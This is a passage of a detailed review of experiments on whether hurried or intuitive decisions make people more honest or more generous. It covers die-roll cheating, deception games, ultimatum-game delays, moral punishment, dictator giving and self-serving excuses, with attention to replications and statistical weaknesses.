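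## Is honesty or lying the first impulse?

Lying differs from keeping money in a sharing game because a liar has to replace the truth with something else. The true answer usually comes to mind first, so rushed people may give it even if they care little about honesty. But the temptation to lie for money may come to mind just as quickly.

Researchers call the two positions the "grace" and "will" hypotheses. According to the grace hypothesis, honesty comes without effort, and people need self-control to override it when they could gain by lying. According to the will hypothesis, people are immediately tempted to lie for gain and need self-control to stay honest. *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis, Verschuere and colleagues, 2019) reviews earlier work that gives both some support. People told to lie answer more slowly than people told to tell the truth, which favours grace, although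 someone following an order has no temptation to resist. People who are short of sleep or worn out behave less ethically, which favours will, although tiredness has effects other than limiting deliberation.

### Die rolls against the clock

Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012), in *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, predicted that hurried people would lie more. They had students roll a die and report the result, with each point reported potentially earning 10 Israeli shekels, about $2.50. Students rolled three times in the first experiment, with only the first roll counting, and once in the second. Each experiment had 72 students, after the researchers dropped a few who missed the deadline.

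| Experiment | Time limit | Average report with the limit | Average report without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rolls, first one counts | 20 seconds | 4.56 | 3.87 |
| One roll | 8 seconds | 4.38 | 3.42 |

Hurried students reported more than the honest average of 3.5 in both experiments, while students who rolled once without a time limit showed no sign of cheating. If every cheat reports a six, an average of 4.38 means about 35% of the hurried students cheated. In the three-roll version, students cheated even with plenty of time, perhaps because a higher number on a later roll gave them an excuse. Forgetting doesn't explain the results, because when Shalvi and colleagues tested the memory of 26 other students under the same time limits, 25 reported their first roll correctly.

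Each group had only 36 students, though, so the estimates are imprecise. An average of 3.42 is consistent with every student being honest, but also with up to about a fifth of them falsely reporting a six.

The students who reported quickly could also have decided to cheat earlier, while reading the instructions, because they knew before they rolled that higher numbers paid more. Foerster, Pfister and colleagues (2013), in *Honesty saves time (and justifications)*, challenged the conclusion with a version in which people rolled an eight-sided die many times. Shalvi's team argued in a reply, also called *Honesty requires time*, that the two studies differed in so many ways that they were hard to compare. They accepted that the immediate decision can be honest in some settings.

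More seriously, the result did not replicate. *Does Honesty Require Time?* (Van der Cruyssen, D'hondt and colleagues, 2020) reports two preregistered repetitions of the single-roll experiment, one with 428 people in large groups and one with another 297 in small groups, which was closer to the original procedure. Time pressure did not increase cheating in either sample. Its correlation with cheating was 0.05 in the first and 0.03 in the second, whereas the averages in the original experiment imply about 0.27. The data were 16 times as likely if time pressure had no effect as if it had one in the first sample, and nearly 10 times as likely in the second. Both samples are consistent with a correlation of up to about 0.14, so a small effect is still possible, but one as large as the original is very unlikely.

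### Lies that cost another player money

In deception games, by contrast, time pressure has mostly made people more honest. In 2017 Valerio Capraro ran an online experiment in which participants belonged to group 1 or group 2 and had to report which. Telling the truth paid the participant and a partner 10 cents each, while lying paid the participant 20 cents and the partner 9. Participants saw their group number only on the decision screen, where some had to answer within five seconds and others had to wait at least thirty. According to counts given by Köbis and colleagues, 57% of the rushed participants told the truth, compared with 44% of those who had to wait.

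Capraro, Schulz and Rand (2018), in *Time pressure and honesty in a deception game*, point out two weaknesses in this design. Lying raised the pair's total earnings from 20 to 29 cents, so some people who had time to think may have lied partly because it increased that total. Rushed people may simply have typed the number they saw, which was always the true one.

They therefore ran a new version with 1,389 Americans. A lie now moved five cents from the partner to the participant and left the total unchanged. Half the participants saw their partner's group number instead of their own, so copying the number on the screen meant lying.

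| Number on the screen | Honest under time pressure | Honest after the wait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own group | 65.5% | 56.8% | 8.7 points |
| Partner's group | 72.5% | 69.7% | 2.8 points |

Honesty rose slightly in the second row, whereas it would have fallen if rushed people had only been copying. That rise could be due to chance, and copying may still explain part of the effect. If copying raised honesty in the first row and lowered it by the same amount in the second, the two differences would imply that time pressure increased honesty by about six points and copying by about three. This split is rough, because the gap between the rows could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.24).

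Only 8.4% of the rushed participants met the five-second deadline. Capraro and colleagues kept the others in the analysis, so dropping late answers can't have produced the result. The rushed group still decided faster, averaging 10.5 seconds compared with 41.4 for the waiting group.

In a 2012 deception game, by contrast, Gunia and colleagues found less lying among participants who had to contemplate before sending an honest or a false message. Köbis and colleagues count 4 liars among the 30 who had to contemplate and 15 among the 34 who did not. Those groups are small. Also, unlike in Capraro's game, the receiver chose whether to follow the message, so a sender who expected disbelief could mislead the receiver by telling the truth.

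### Working out the lie

People in a die-roll game know from the start that a six pays most, but participants in Capraro's game had to read a group number and work out which answer was false before they could lie. When they saw their partner's number, they also had to infer their own, and under time pressure they took 11.2 seconds instead of 9.8. Time pressure may therefore have increased honesty by leaving people too little time to find the profitable answer. Capraro's 2024 meta-analysis fits this explanation, since it found that intuition increases truth-telling when the most profitable answer takes effort to find.

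But the effort of inventing a lie can't explain every case. In *Limited capacity to lie*, Van 't Veer, Stel and van Beest (2014) had people roll a die while holding something in memory. A heavier memory load reduced lying about the roll that earned money, but not about two later rolls that didn't. Inventing a higher number takes very little thought, so even a simple lie may need some spare attention, perhaps because people first have to weigh whether to tell it.

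People also have to notice that they can lie. *Deception under Time Pressure* (Konrad, Lohse and Simon, 2017) describes an experiment in which the chance to lie came as a surprise. Students in Munich spun a computerised wheel that assigned them €4 with a probability of 80% and €10 otherwise. They learned only afterwards that they had to report the result and that the report alone would determine their payment. Some had eight seconds to click one of two buttons, and others had to wait sixty seconds first.

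The table covers the 305 students who drew €4 and reported in time.

| | Eight-second limit | Sixty-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely reported €10 | 23% | 35% |
| Said they had noticed that they could choose freely | 40% | 65% |
| Falsely reported €10, among those who had noticed | 49% | 47% |

The wait raised the share who noticed by 25 percentage points. About half of those who notice go on to lie, so this should raise lying by about 12 points, enough to account for the whole difference between 23% and 35%. On these figures, waiting led more people to notice but had no detectable effect on whether they then lied.

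The students in the eight-second group then had an unannounced minute to reconsider. Lying in this group rose from 23% to 49%. Of those who had reported honestly, 36% switched to lying, while about 5% of the liars switched to the truth. Asking them to report again may itself have drawn their attention to the option of lying, since 49% is well above the rate in the group that had waited from the start.

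The explanation depends on what students said about themselves after reporting. An honest student might have found it easier to say that lying had not occurred to her. But students who drew €10 had no lie to explain, and under time pressure they were also less likely to notice the opportunity to lie (43% compared with 61%). Selection is harder to rule out. Students who noticed the opportunity within eight seconds may have been the most interested in the money, so comparing them with everyone who noticed it within a minute could hide an effect of time on the decision itself.

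Konrad and colleagues also left out 32 students with low incomes who missed the deadline. If all 32 had been about to lie, the difference in lying would almost disappear. It is unlikely that they all were, because liars who met the deadline took only half a second longer than honest students.

If people under time pressure are honest because they don't notice the chance to lie, their honesty is weak evidence about their moral impulses. The effect also wouldn't carry over to situations where people know in advance that they could lie, such as filing an expense claim or a tax return.

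### Does it matter who gets hurt?

Köbis and colleagues proposed a different explanation for the contradictory results. Their team included Shalvi and Bereby-Meyer, who had found that rushing people makes them lie more, and Rand, who had found that it makes them more honest. They argued that people have one impulse to take the money and another to avoid hurting anyone. People feel only the first impulse when the victim is abstract, such as a research budget, but the two may cancel out when the victim is concrete, such as another participant.

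A meta-analysis pooled 73 studies with 12,711 people to test whether promoting intuition makes people more likely to lie. The victim was abstract in 57 of the studies and concrete in 16. With an abstract victim, promoting intuition raised the odds of lying by 46%. If 30% of people normally lie, that would bring the share to about 38%. With a concrete victim, it made almost no difference. A second analysis of 50 studies with 6,473 people measured how much people lied and found the same pattern, although only five of those studies had a concrete victim.

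The direct evidence that the type of victim matters is weaker than these two results suggest, because the difference between them just misses significance (*p* = 0.052). The difference is much clearer when Köbis and colleagues keep only the seven most precise studies, where intuition increased lying with an abstract victim and reduced it with a concrete one. But all four of these studies with a concrete victim used Capraro's group-number game, and none of the others did. The contrast could therefore equally be due to the effort of finding the lie or to concern for the victim.

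The size of the effects in that game also counts somewhat against concern for the victim as the explanation. In 2017, when a lie cost the partner one cent, time pressure raised honesty by about 12 points. In the later version, when a lie cost the partner five cents, the overall rise was about 6 points. The comparison is rough because the gain from lying also fell, from ten cents to five, but the effect was not larger when a lie did more harm.

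The average for abstract victims has problems too:

- Results varied enormously. The range that Köbis and colleagues give for individual studies runs from less than half the normal odds of lying to about five times the normal odds.
- Two of the studies that point towards honesty, the Munich experiment and the one with a memory load, had abstract victims.
- Of the 73 studies, 30 relied on the disputed method of tiring people out beforehand, and only 14 used time pressure.
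- The two large replications of the single-roll experiment came too late for the meta-analysis, which includes only a pilot of 17 people from that team. Another 725 people who showed no effect would presumably have lowered the average.
- In the analysis of how much people lied, the most precise study with an abstract victim pointed slightly towards intuitive honesty, and the estimate moved towards dishonesty as the team added smaller studies, possibly because null results went unpublished.

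A fairer test varies the victim within a single experiment, as Pitesa, Thau and Pillutla did in 2013. They found the predicted reversal, but they had only about 25 people in each group and used a tiring task instead of time pressure. Köbis and colleagues called for preregistered experiments of this kind.

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, ran an experiment with 764 people in China. Participants rolled three virtual dice on their phones and reported the first result, earning 1 yuan per point. The program never showed a six on the first roll, so everyone could gain by lying. It also recorded the true number, so the researchers knew who had cheated. Some participants believed they were sharing 7 yuan with another player, who would get less if they reported a higher number. The others believed they were playing alone. Half of each group had 13 seconds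 for the whole task.

| Victim | Cheated with the 13-second limit | Cheated without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Another player | 30.9% | 29.3% |
| Nobody in particular | 23.0% | 20.4% |

Time pressure had no significant effect with either kind of victim. Participants cheated more when the money came from another player (*p* = 0.045), although concern for a victim should have made them cheat less. Cheng and colleagues suggest that sharing a fixed sum may have felt like a contest, in which trying to win is acceptable.

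This is the most direct test of the victim account so far, and the result went against it, but the test was not severe. Participants without a time limit took 14.1 seconds on average and those with one took 10.4, including time spent rolling the dice. The groups also gave similar ratings of the pressure they felt, at 2.65 and 2.39 out of 5. Participants may have suspected, correctly, that the program knew what they had rolled. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference between the two kinds of victim.

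Yin and Zhang (2025), in *Intuition or Deliberation?*, contrasted fast and slow answers more sharply and found support for the victim account. Their 80 Chinese adolescents looked at pairs of pictures and earned money whenever they said they had found three differences. Some pairs had only one or two differences, so claiming three was false. In this two-response design, they first answered within 1.2 seconds while remembering a pattern, then answered again after seeing the pictures a second time and waiting at least three seconds. Their claims affected only themselves in one round, while in the other, any money they gave up went to another player.

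Yin and Zhang chose the adolescents from the extremes of a much larger group. Half had scored high on a questionnaire about honesty and humility and had then reported honestly in a dice task, while the other half had scored low and cheated.

| Adolescents | Another player loses | First answers that were lies | Second answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | No | 34% | 38% |
| Honest | Yes | 21% | 23% |
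| Dishonest | No | 67% | 56% |
| Dishonest | Yes | 49% | 58% |

Averaged over both groups, adolescents lied more in their first answers than in their second when nobody else lost money, and less when another player did, as the victim account predicts. But the difference without a victim comes entirely from the dishonest adolescents. With a victim, the small change among the honest ones was not significant (*p* = 0.066).

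Some of the apparent lies may have been mistakes. Even the honest adolescents falsely claimed three differences in a third of cases when they played alone, and someone who sees two landscapes for four seconds can sincerely miscount. The second answer always followed a second look at the pictures, so it reflected more information as well as more thought. Such mistakes don't easily explain why the effect reversed for the dishonest group when another player stood to lose. Still, a preregistered experiment with 764 people is better evidence about the average person than one with 80 people from the two extremes.

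### Habitual cheats and habitual truth-tellers

The grace and will hypotheses may each describe some people. In 2009 Joshua Greene and Joseph Paxton scanned the brains of people who had chances to cheat for money, and later researchers have cited their study in support of both hypotheses. Shalvi and colleagues cite it because areas linked to self-control were active when people tried to refrain from lying, while Konrad and colleagues cite it because cheating took longer than honesty. These observations can both be right if some people have to resist the urge to lie and others have to talk themselves into lying.

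In *When honest people cheat, and cheaters are honest*, Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2020) tested this idea with brain scans. To identify individual lies, they used the picture task that Yin and Zhang later adapted. Half the pairs had three differences and half had one or two, but participants believed every pair had three.

Speer and colleagues studied participants who ranged from almost never cheating to cheating most of the time. They looked at brain areas that respond when someone detects a conflict or holds back a response. In frequent cheaters, these areas were more active when they answered honestly. In generally honest people, higher activity in one of these areas was associated with a greater chance of cheating. They concluded that self-control helps people depart from their own "moral default", whether that is honesty or cheating.

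The scans also suggest what sets the default. Abe (2020), in *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty*, reports that activity in a reward-responsive brain area predicted how often people cheated. The most honest people showed more activity in a network that Speer and colleagues associate with thinking about oneself. Speer and colleagues interpret this activity as concern for a moral self-image, but Abe allows for other interpretations of the network.

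These correlations have a simpler explanation. Speer and colleagues identified each person's default from how often that person cheated in the same task, so lying was unusual for honest people and telling the truth was unusual for cheats. Any unusual answer may require more control, even in a task with no moral content. If so, the scans would show that people find it harder to depart from a habit, but not that the habit is a moral one.

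*Different Neural Mechanisms Underlie Non-habitual Honesty and Non-habitual Cheating*, a follow-up by the same team, gives some reason to think that morality matters. One of the control areas was equally active on average when cheats were honest and when honest people cheated, but the detailed pattern of activity differed. The team suggests that both groups may recognise the same norm against cheating, with cheats using control to follow it and honest people using control to break it. They also mention that the two groups may simply have different motives to suppress.

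Experiments that change people's state give better evidence of cause. *The acute effects of stress on dishonesty are moderated by individual differences in moral default* measured how often people cheated before and after stress. With everyone included, stress mainly affected those who already cheated often. With the most extreme 10% removed, stress increased cheating a lot among cheats and reduced it somewhat among honest people. This resembles Chen and Krajbich's finding that time pressure strengthens selfish and generous leanings. But stress is not the same as having less time to think, and the decrease among honest people depended on that exclusion.

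Decision times are weak evidence of which impulse comes first, as they are in sharing games. Li, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive control in honesty and dishonesty under different conflict scenarios*, showed students a square full of dots and asked which side of a diagonal had more. Answering "right" paid ten times as much as answering "left", whether or not it was correct. When the two sides were nearly equal, students who never cheated on the obvious cases took longer than those who did, 665 milliseconds compared with 551 in the second of two studies. Li and colleagues take this as support for the will hypothesis, but they caution about relying on reaction times. The honest students may have been slower because they had to estimate which side had more dots, while a student who intended to press "right" anyway had no need to look closely.

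If honest people have an honest first impulse, time pressure should make them cheat less. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues instead found that people who said being moral was very important to them cheated more when hurried. That result is weak (*p* = 0.046, among ten interactions in the same model) and relies on a questionnaire, where people may overstate how much they care about being moral.

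Yin and Zhang's adolescents, whom they selected partly by behaviour, fit the idea better, but only when nobody else lost money. In that case, the honest group lied less in their first answers than in their second, and the dishonest group lied more. When another player stood to lose money, the dishonest group also lied less at first, 49% of the time compared with 58% after they had thought. If that result holds up, a habitual cheat's first impulse depends partly on whether someone else would lose money, and extra time to think can make the same person more honest in one case and less honest in the other.

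## Does delay change how people share money and respond to unfair offers?

Time limits barely change how much people contribute to a common pot, but they may have more effect on how people respond to unfair treatment. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. In *Bargaining under time pressure in an experimental ultimatum game*, Sutter, Kocher and Strauß (2003) found that responders rejected more offers under a tight time limit than under a very loose one, even after accounting for offer size. The difference vanished as participants repeated the game, so time pressure may matter mainly while the situation is new.

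### Waiting before answering a low offer

In one experiment, a longer wait had a much larger effect. Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 students in Maastricht divide €10 in pairs. Half of the responders accepted or rejected the offer as soon as they saw it, then filled in a questionnaire. The other half filled in the questionnaire between seeing the offer and deciding, which delayed their decision by about ten minutes.

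In *Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (2008), Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz tested a 24-hour wait in an online experiment with 1,250 people. Proposers could split ten units equally or keep eight. Responders answered immediately and then learned they could change their answer a day later. In the cash version, each unit paid one euro. In the lottery version, each unit bought a ticket worth one euro on average, with six prizes of €500. The researchers used the lottery to make the stakes feel high at low cost.

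| Experiment | Offer out of 10 | Length of wait | Accepted at once | Accepted after the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimm and Mengel | 1 | 10 minutes | 0% | 66% |
| Grimm and Mengel | 2 | 10 minutes | 16% | 75% |
| Oechssler and colleagues, cash | 2 | 24 hours | 57% | 61% |
| Oechssler and colleagues, lottery | 2 | 24 hours | 72% | 79% |

The Maastricht effect is very large, but it comes from few people. Each condition had only 42 responders, and many of them received offers too generous to show whether delay mattered. For offers of €2, the difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048).

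In the lottery version of the online experiment, 11 people who had rejected the unequal offer accepted it a day later, while 3 switched the other way. Oechssler and colleagues report this as significant in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.029), but a two-sided test gives about 0.057. In the cash version, 9 people switched to accepting and 6 to rejecting. Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when people see the stakes as high. That may be right, but the acceptance rate rose by seven points in the lottery version and three in the cash version, and the difference between those increases could easily be due to chance.

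The two experiments' results differ more for immediate responses than for delayed ones. When responders could answer at once for cash, 16% accepted €2 in Maastricht and 57% did online. After the wait, 75% accepted in Maastricht and 61% online. The online responders had committed to an answer before the wait began, and some may have stuck to it to seem consistent.

*The effects of time delay in reciprocity games* (Neo, Yu and colleagues, 2013) also found fewer rejections after a delay. Capraro's 2024 meta-analysis estimates that promoting intuition raises rejections. However, *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024) cites about as many studies that failed to find this pattern, or found the reverse, as studies that support it.

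Waits of a few seconds may work differently from waits of ten minutes. In *Fast to Forgive, Slow to Retaliate*, Ferguson, Maltby and colleagues (2014) showed 204 students 64 offers each for splitting £10, ranging from £5 to £1, and made them wait 1, 2, 8 or 15 seconds before answering. They predicted that people would accept a slightly unfair offer of £4 on impulse but reject it more often after thinking, and would reject £1 however long they waited. The results fit these predictions, but the evidence that the effect of waiting depended on the offer is weak because it too relies on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.0285).

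The one-second wait also didn't force anyone to be quick, because students could take as long as they liked once it was over. Those who answered faster after the wait accepted £4 offers more often and £1 offers less often. But most people probably find it easy to accept £4 and reject £1, and easy choices are fast whether or not they are intuitive.

### Anger or a fairness norm?

Suppose 100 responders are each offered €2 out of €10. At the rates in Maastricht, 84 would reject the offer if they answered at once, but only 25 would if they waited ten minutes. The wait would therefore stop 59 pairs from leaving with nothing. In total, those responders would gain €118 and their proposers €472.

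If the 59 responders would have rejected the offer out of anger, the wait kept them from hurting the proposer and themselves, which most people would call an improvement. But if they would have rejected it to uphold a norm of fairness, the same change in behaviour counts as a moral failure, because the wait led them to take €2 and let an unfair proposer keep €8.

Rejections help enforce fairness. According to Grimm and Mengel, a proposer who cared only about money would have earned the most by offering €5 when responders answered at once and €1 when they had to wait. After a wait, an offer of €1 or €2 earned the proposer about €6 on average, more than an equal split could. Proposers knew in advance whether responders would have to wait, and they made somewhat more offers of €1 or nothing when there was a wait (*p* = 0.06).

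In the online experiment, people who received the unequal offer reported more anger and envy than those who received an equal one. One responder who rejected an offer and later accepted it wrote that they had first rejected it to get back at the proposer. But 9 of the 11 people who changed their minds and accepted in the lottery version said they did so because two tickets are better than none.

Neo and colleagues also studied an investment game, in which one player entrusts money to another, who decides how much to return. Delay had no detectable effect on the amount returned. If waiting made people greedier, they should have returned less. This suggests that delay acts on the response to bad treatment more than on self-interest in general. Their follow-up study of emotions fits this explanation less well. People reported more satisfaction after a delay, as one would expect if they had calmed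 down, but those whose satisfaction rose were more likely to reject the offer.

Brain research has not settled the matter either. A region of the prefrontal cortex involved in self-control is active when people consider unfair offers. Some researchers think it restrains an angry impulse to reject the offer, while others think it restrains a selfish impulse to accept. Grimm and Mengel think their result favours the first view, because people rejected fewer offers after waiting. However, Ferguson and colleagues cite a study that favours the second, in which disrupting this region made people accept more unfair offers.

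The two motives can also occur together, since people often get angry because someone has broken a norm. Earlier work by Brañas-Garza and colleagues found both fair-minded and spiteful people among those who reject low offers, so a delay may calm some of them and weaken the principles of others.

The students in Maastricht may not have deliberated at all. During the ten-minute wait they filled in a questionnaire containing neutral questions, such as their favourite colour, puzzles like those in intelligence tests, or questions about social justice. The type of questionnaire made no significant difference, although there were so few low offers that only a very large difference would have shown up. If puzzles work as well as thinking about justice, the effect may come from time away from the offer.

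### Punishing partners who cheat

People's choices are easier to interpret in a game that separates cooperation from punishment. Mieth and colleagues used such a game to show that cognitive load makes people less inclined to punish partners who have cheated them. Philippsen and colleagues, from the same group, later used it to study time pressure and deliberation.

Participants played a prisoner's dilemma once with each of 20 partners. If both players cooperated, each gained 10 cents. A player who defected against a cooperator gained 20 cents, and the cooperator lost 10. The participant could then pay to take money from the partner, at one cent for every ten cents taken. The partners were really computer programs, and half defected.

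The researchers define moral punishment as a cooperator punishing a partner for defecting. Some people punish almost anyone, so the researchers first estimated a general readiness to punish, *b*, from how often people punished partners after both had cooperated. If *m* is the probability of specifically moral punishment, a cooperator punishes a defector with probability *m* + (1 − *m*)*b*. For example, if cooperators punish 10% of partners who also cooperated and 55% of partners who defected, then *m* is (0.55 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10), or 50%.

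In the first experiment, participants either had five seconds for each decision or could take their time. In the second, some had to wait 30 seconds before deciding on a punishment and were told to think carefully. In the third, everyone waited 30 seconds, but some had to consider whether punishing would be profitable and others whether the partner deserved it.

| Comparison | Number of people | Moral punishment | General readiness to punish | Cooperation |
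|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-second limit, compared with no limit | 206 | Lower | Higher | No clear change |
| 30-second pause, compared with no pause | 508 | Higher | No clear change | Lower |
| Considering profit, compared with considering fairness | 527 | Lower | Higher | Lower |

Time pressure also made defectors more likely to punish partners who had cooperated, which is hard to defend as justice. If moral punishment is ethical, these results suggest that deliberation makes people more ethical, while the ultimatum results suggest the opposite.

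The results may differ because of what people did while they waited. In this experiment, the partner's photograph and a summary of who had gained and lost stayed on the screen for all 30 seconds. The students in Maastricht spent their ten minutes on an unrelated questionnaire. Anger may fade when people turn to something else and persist when they keep looking at the person who cheated them. No one has tested this by varying only the activity during the wait. The cost of punishing someone also differed. Taking €8 from an unfair proposer costs the responder €2, but here a participant could take 30 cents from a partner for 3 cents.

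The statistical tests overstate the certainty of the results because they treat each person's 20 decisions as if they came from different people. In the first experiment, the typical punishment decision took 2.4 seconds under time pressure and 3.5 seconds without it, so even people with unlimited time spent little of it reflecting. The researchers did not preregister the experiments. They acknowledge that participants were punishing partners who had wronged them, so even "moral" punishment may have been retaliation.

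In the second experiment, the thirty-second pause made people punish defectors more but cooperate less themselves. It also made people who had defected more likely to punish partners who had also defected, which Philippsen and colleagues call hypocritical punishment. Because the pause came only after people had decided whether to cooperate or defect, the researchers suspect that it put them in a more calculating frame of mind for the later rounds.

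In the third experiment, people who considered profit were less likely to cooperate and to punish cheats than people who considered fairness, although both groups waited equally long. This shows that the content of deliberation matters, but no group deliberated without guidance, so we can't tell which set of instructions had the effect. Asking people whether a partner "deserves a punishment" may also hint at the expected answer.

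### Giving without any provocation

A dictator's gift is a simpler measure of generosity, because the recipient has done nothing to provoke or deserve it. In *Altruism, fast and slow*, Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens pooled 60 experiments in which 12,574 people divided money between themselves and another participant or a charity. They found almost no average effect of promoting intuition (95% confidence interval −0.070 to 0.041 standard deviations). If the standard deviation of gifts is 25% of the money, the interval excludes an average change of more than about two percentage points in either direction.

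None of the methods reliably changed how much people gave. Time pressure lowered giving by 0.034 standard deviations and cognitive load raised it by 0.021, but neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. Thirteen individual experiments found a significant effect, with intuition lowering giving in eight and raising it in five.

An average near zero could hide opposite effects in different situations, so the team checked whether the results depended on the stakes, the country, the type of participant or whether the money went to a charity, and found that they did not. In one possible exception, promoting intuition seemed to make people more generous when the money started out with the recipient and the dictator could take it. But only eight experiments used this version, and the difference was significant in just one of the team's three analyses.

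The same team then ran an experiment designed to work even if some people are generous by impulse and others selfish. They reasoned that overruling either impulse uses up self-control. Some dictators made 16 choices between helping themselves and helping the recipient, such as £8 each or £12 for themselves and nothing for the recipient. For the other dictators, the option that paid them more also paid the recipient more, so they did not have to overrule either impulse.

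Everyone then spent five minutes on a Stroop task, naming the colour of the text when the word itself named a different colour. If self-control runs down with use, which is disputed, dictators who had struggled with their impulses should have done worse. The team found no evidence that they did, which under that assumption is evidence against a widespread inner conflict over giving. The result is only weak evidence against De Neys's account, in which deliberation usually agrees with the first impulse, because most people would then have had no conflict.

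### Are women generous by impulse?

The best-known claim about differences between people is that intuition increases giving among women but not among men. Rand, Brescoll and colleagues (2016), in *Social heuristics and social roles*, argued that people expect women to be altruistic and punish them more than men when they are not. Under the social heuristics hypothesis, women should then be more likely to develop a habit of giving. A meta-analysis of 22 dictator-game experiments supported the claim.

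Rand and colleagues followed this up with an experiment on 1,831 people. They asked participants how well traditionally masculine words, such as "dominance", and traditionally feminine words, such as "warmth", described them. The more a woman favoured the masculine words over the feminine ones, the more deliberation reduced her giving.

Later data did not support the gender difference. Fromell and her co-authors had separate results for women and men from 50 experiments, 32 of which Rand's group did not have. They excluded four of the original experiments because those involved deceiving participants. The table shows the effect of promoting intuition on giving, in standard deviations.

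| Experiments | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 18 from the original analysis | 0.135 | −0.078 |
| 32 others | −0.070 | −0.066 |
| All 50 | −0.008 | −0.079 |

The 18 original experiments still show the effect among women, so excluding the four that used deception doesn't explain why it disappeared overall. In the other 32, the estimates for women and men are almost identical. Across all 50, intuition slightly reduced giving among men (*p* = 0.002), but the difference between men and women was not significant. *Altruism, fast and slow* warns that both the original finding and the later one about men may be false positives. The separate follow-up experiment with 1,831 people compares women with one another, so it can't show that women in general give more on impulse.

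### Equal shares or a larger total

Generosity and equality are easy to confuse because in many games the same choice serves both. Suppose a person can either give herself and another player $10 each, or take $10 and give the other player $18. If she cares about the total, which economists call social efficiency, she will pick the unequal split. The equal split appeals to people who value equality, but also to spiteful people who hate getting less than the other player.

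Capraro, Corgnet and colleagues (2016), in *Deliberation favors social efficiency by helping people disregard their relative shares*, used six choices about dividing money to sort people by motive. Participants in the United States and India either made each choice in less than five seconds or had to wait at least fifteen. Of the 316 people in these two conditions, those who had to wait were more likely to favour the larger total (*p* < 0.01). They were also less likely to count as egalitarian or spiteful, but each result was significant under only one of the two definitions the researchers tried. The wait had no significant effect on how many people simply maximised their own earnings.

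A responder who rejects €2 out of €10 in an ultimatum game destroys the whole €10 to avoid an unequal split. If time to think makes people care less about relative shares and more about totals, they should accept more low offers after a delay, without becoming greedier. Capraro and colleagues suggest that the same shift might also help explain the inconsistent results in public goods games. Contributing raises the group's total but may leave the contributor with less than a free-rider, so hurry could discourage contributions by making people care less about the total and more about relative shares.

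The idea doesn't fit every result, because people paid to punish defectors more after a thirty-second pause, even though this also reduces the total. Giving up equality for a larger total is also not clearly better or worse behavior, so people who rank the two values differently will disagree about whether deliberation helped.

*Time pressure increases children's aversion to advantageous inequity* (Corbit, 2024) found a related pattern in Canadian children aged 4 to 10. Two children sat facing each other, and one accepted or rejected divisions of candy. If that child rejected a division, neither child got anything. Some children had to decide as fast as possible, while others had to wait ten seconds.

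From about the age of six, children began to reject divisions that gave them four candies and the other child one. This tendency increased more steeply with age among the hurried children than among those who had to wait (*p* = 0.03). When the deciding child would get one candy and the other child four, the time condition made no detectable difference. This division more closely resembles a low ultimatum offer, so the study does not support the idea that hurry makes children angrier about getting less. The study included only about 40 children in each condition, all from one rural community, and needs to be replicated.

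Corbit interprets the result as evidence that intuition strengthens a concern for fairness. A child who rejects four candies gives up a lot for equality, but also takes away the other child's only candy. Children who had time to think and accepted may have wanted the other child to have something, or just wanted the four candies. Both motives lead to the same choice, so the game can't show whether the extra time made the children kinder or greedier.

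## When does deliberation supply excuses for selfish choices?

Someone tempted to keep money or tell a profitable lie usually also wants to think well of herself. With time to think, she may see that the choice is wrong. She may also find a reason why it is acceptable, such as that nobody will really be hurt. Psychologists call such a reason a self-serving justification. If people often use their thinking time to find these justifications, deliberation could make them behave worse even though they care about being good.

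Ziva Kunda described the general process, motivated reasoning, in a 1990 review. People who want to reach a conclusion look for evidence in its favour and examine the evidence against it more harshly. But Kunda argued that they can reach it only if they can make a case that would seem reasonable to a neutral observer.

In 2001, Jonathan Haidt argued that moral judgements come mostly from quick intuitions, and that people then look for reasons to defend them, much as a lawyer argues for a client. Part of his evidence was that some people kept calling a harmless taboo act wrong after they had run out of reasons.

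The two accounts suggest different effects of extra time. If reasons mostly come after the choice, more time should give people better explanations but change few of their choices. If people need a good enough reason before they act, more time could make them more selfish, but only when there is a plausible reason to find.

In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely applied a similar idea to cheating. Under their theory of self-concept maintenance, many people cheat for money, but only as much as they can while still seeing themselves as honest. A good excuse would let them cheat more.

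Most experiments vary only whether an excuse is available. To test whether deliberation supplies the excuse, researchers would also have to vary how much time people have to decide.

### Die rolls that don't count

*Justified ethicality* (2011), by Shalvi's team, reports one of the best-known experiments on this question. In its version of the die-roll task, some people rolled once. Others rolled three times, supposedly to check that the die was fair, but were told to report only the first roll. The average report was 3.97 among those who rolled once and 4.45 among the others, according to figures from the experiment cited in *Pre-Analysis Plan* (Ay, Berge and Nødtvedt, 2019).

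Honest reports would average 3.5, and a group that always reported the best of three rolls would average 4.96. An average of 4.45 could mean that about two-thirds of the group reported their best roll and the rest were honest, or that 38% claimed a six whatever they rolled and the rest were honest. The second pattern would produce more ones, because someone who reports the best of three rolls says "one" only if all three rolls were ones, a 1 in 216 chance. Shalvi's team found that the reports resembled the best-of-three pattern, as if people had allowed themselves to report a number they had really seen. Other participants judged it less of a lie to report such a number than to invent one.

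Bassarak and colleagues (2017) give an everyday example. An employee who lives 19.5 km from work watches a colleague enter 20 km in a tax calculator, which brings a higher refund. The false figure may then seem like rounding.

Ay and colleagues later ran a much larger test, published as *Strategic curiosity* (2024). They used a virtual die that recorded every roll, so they knew who had lied and by how much. The table gives average reports for the 1,559 people in their data.

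| Rolls before reporting the first one | Number of people | Average report |
|---|---|---|
| One | 406 | 3.95 |
| Three | 382 | 4.17 |
| As many as they liked | 388 | 3.95 |
| As many as they liked, but later rolls showed only symbols | 383 | 4.13 |

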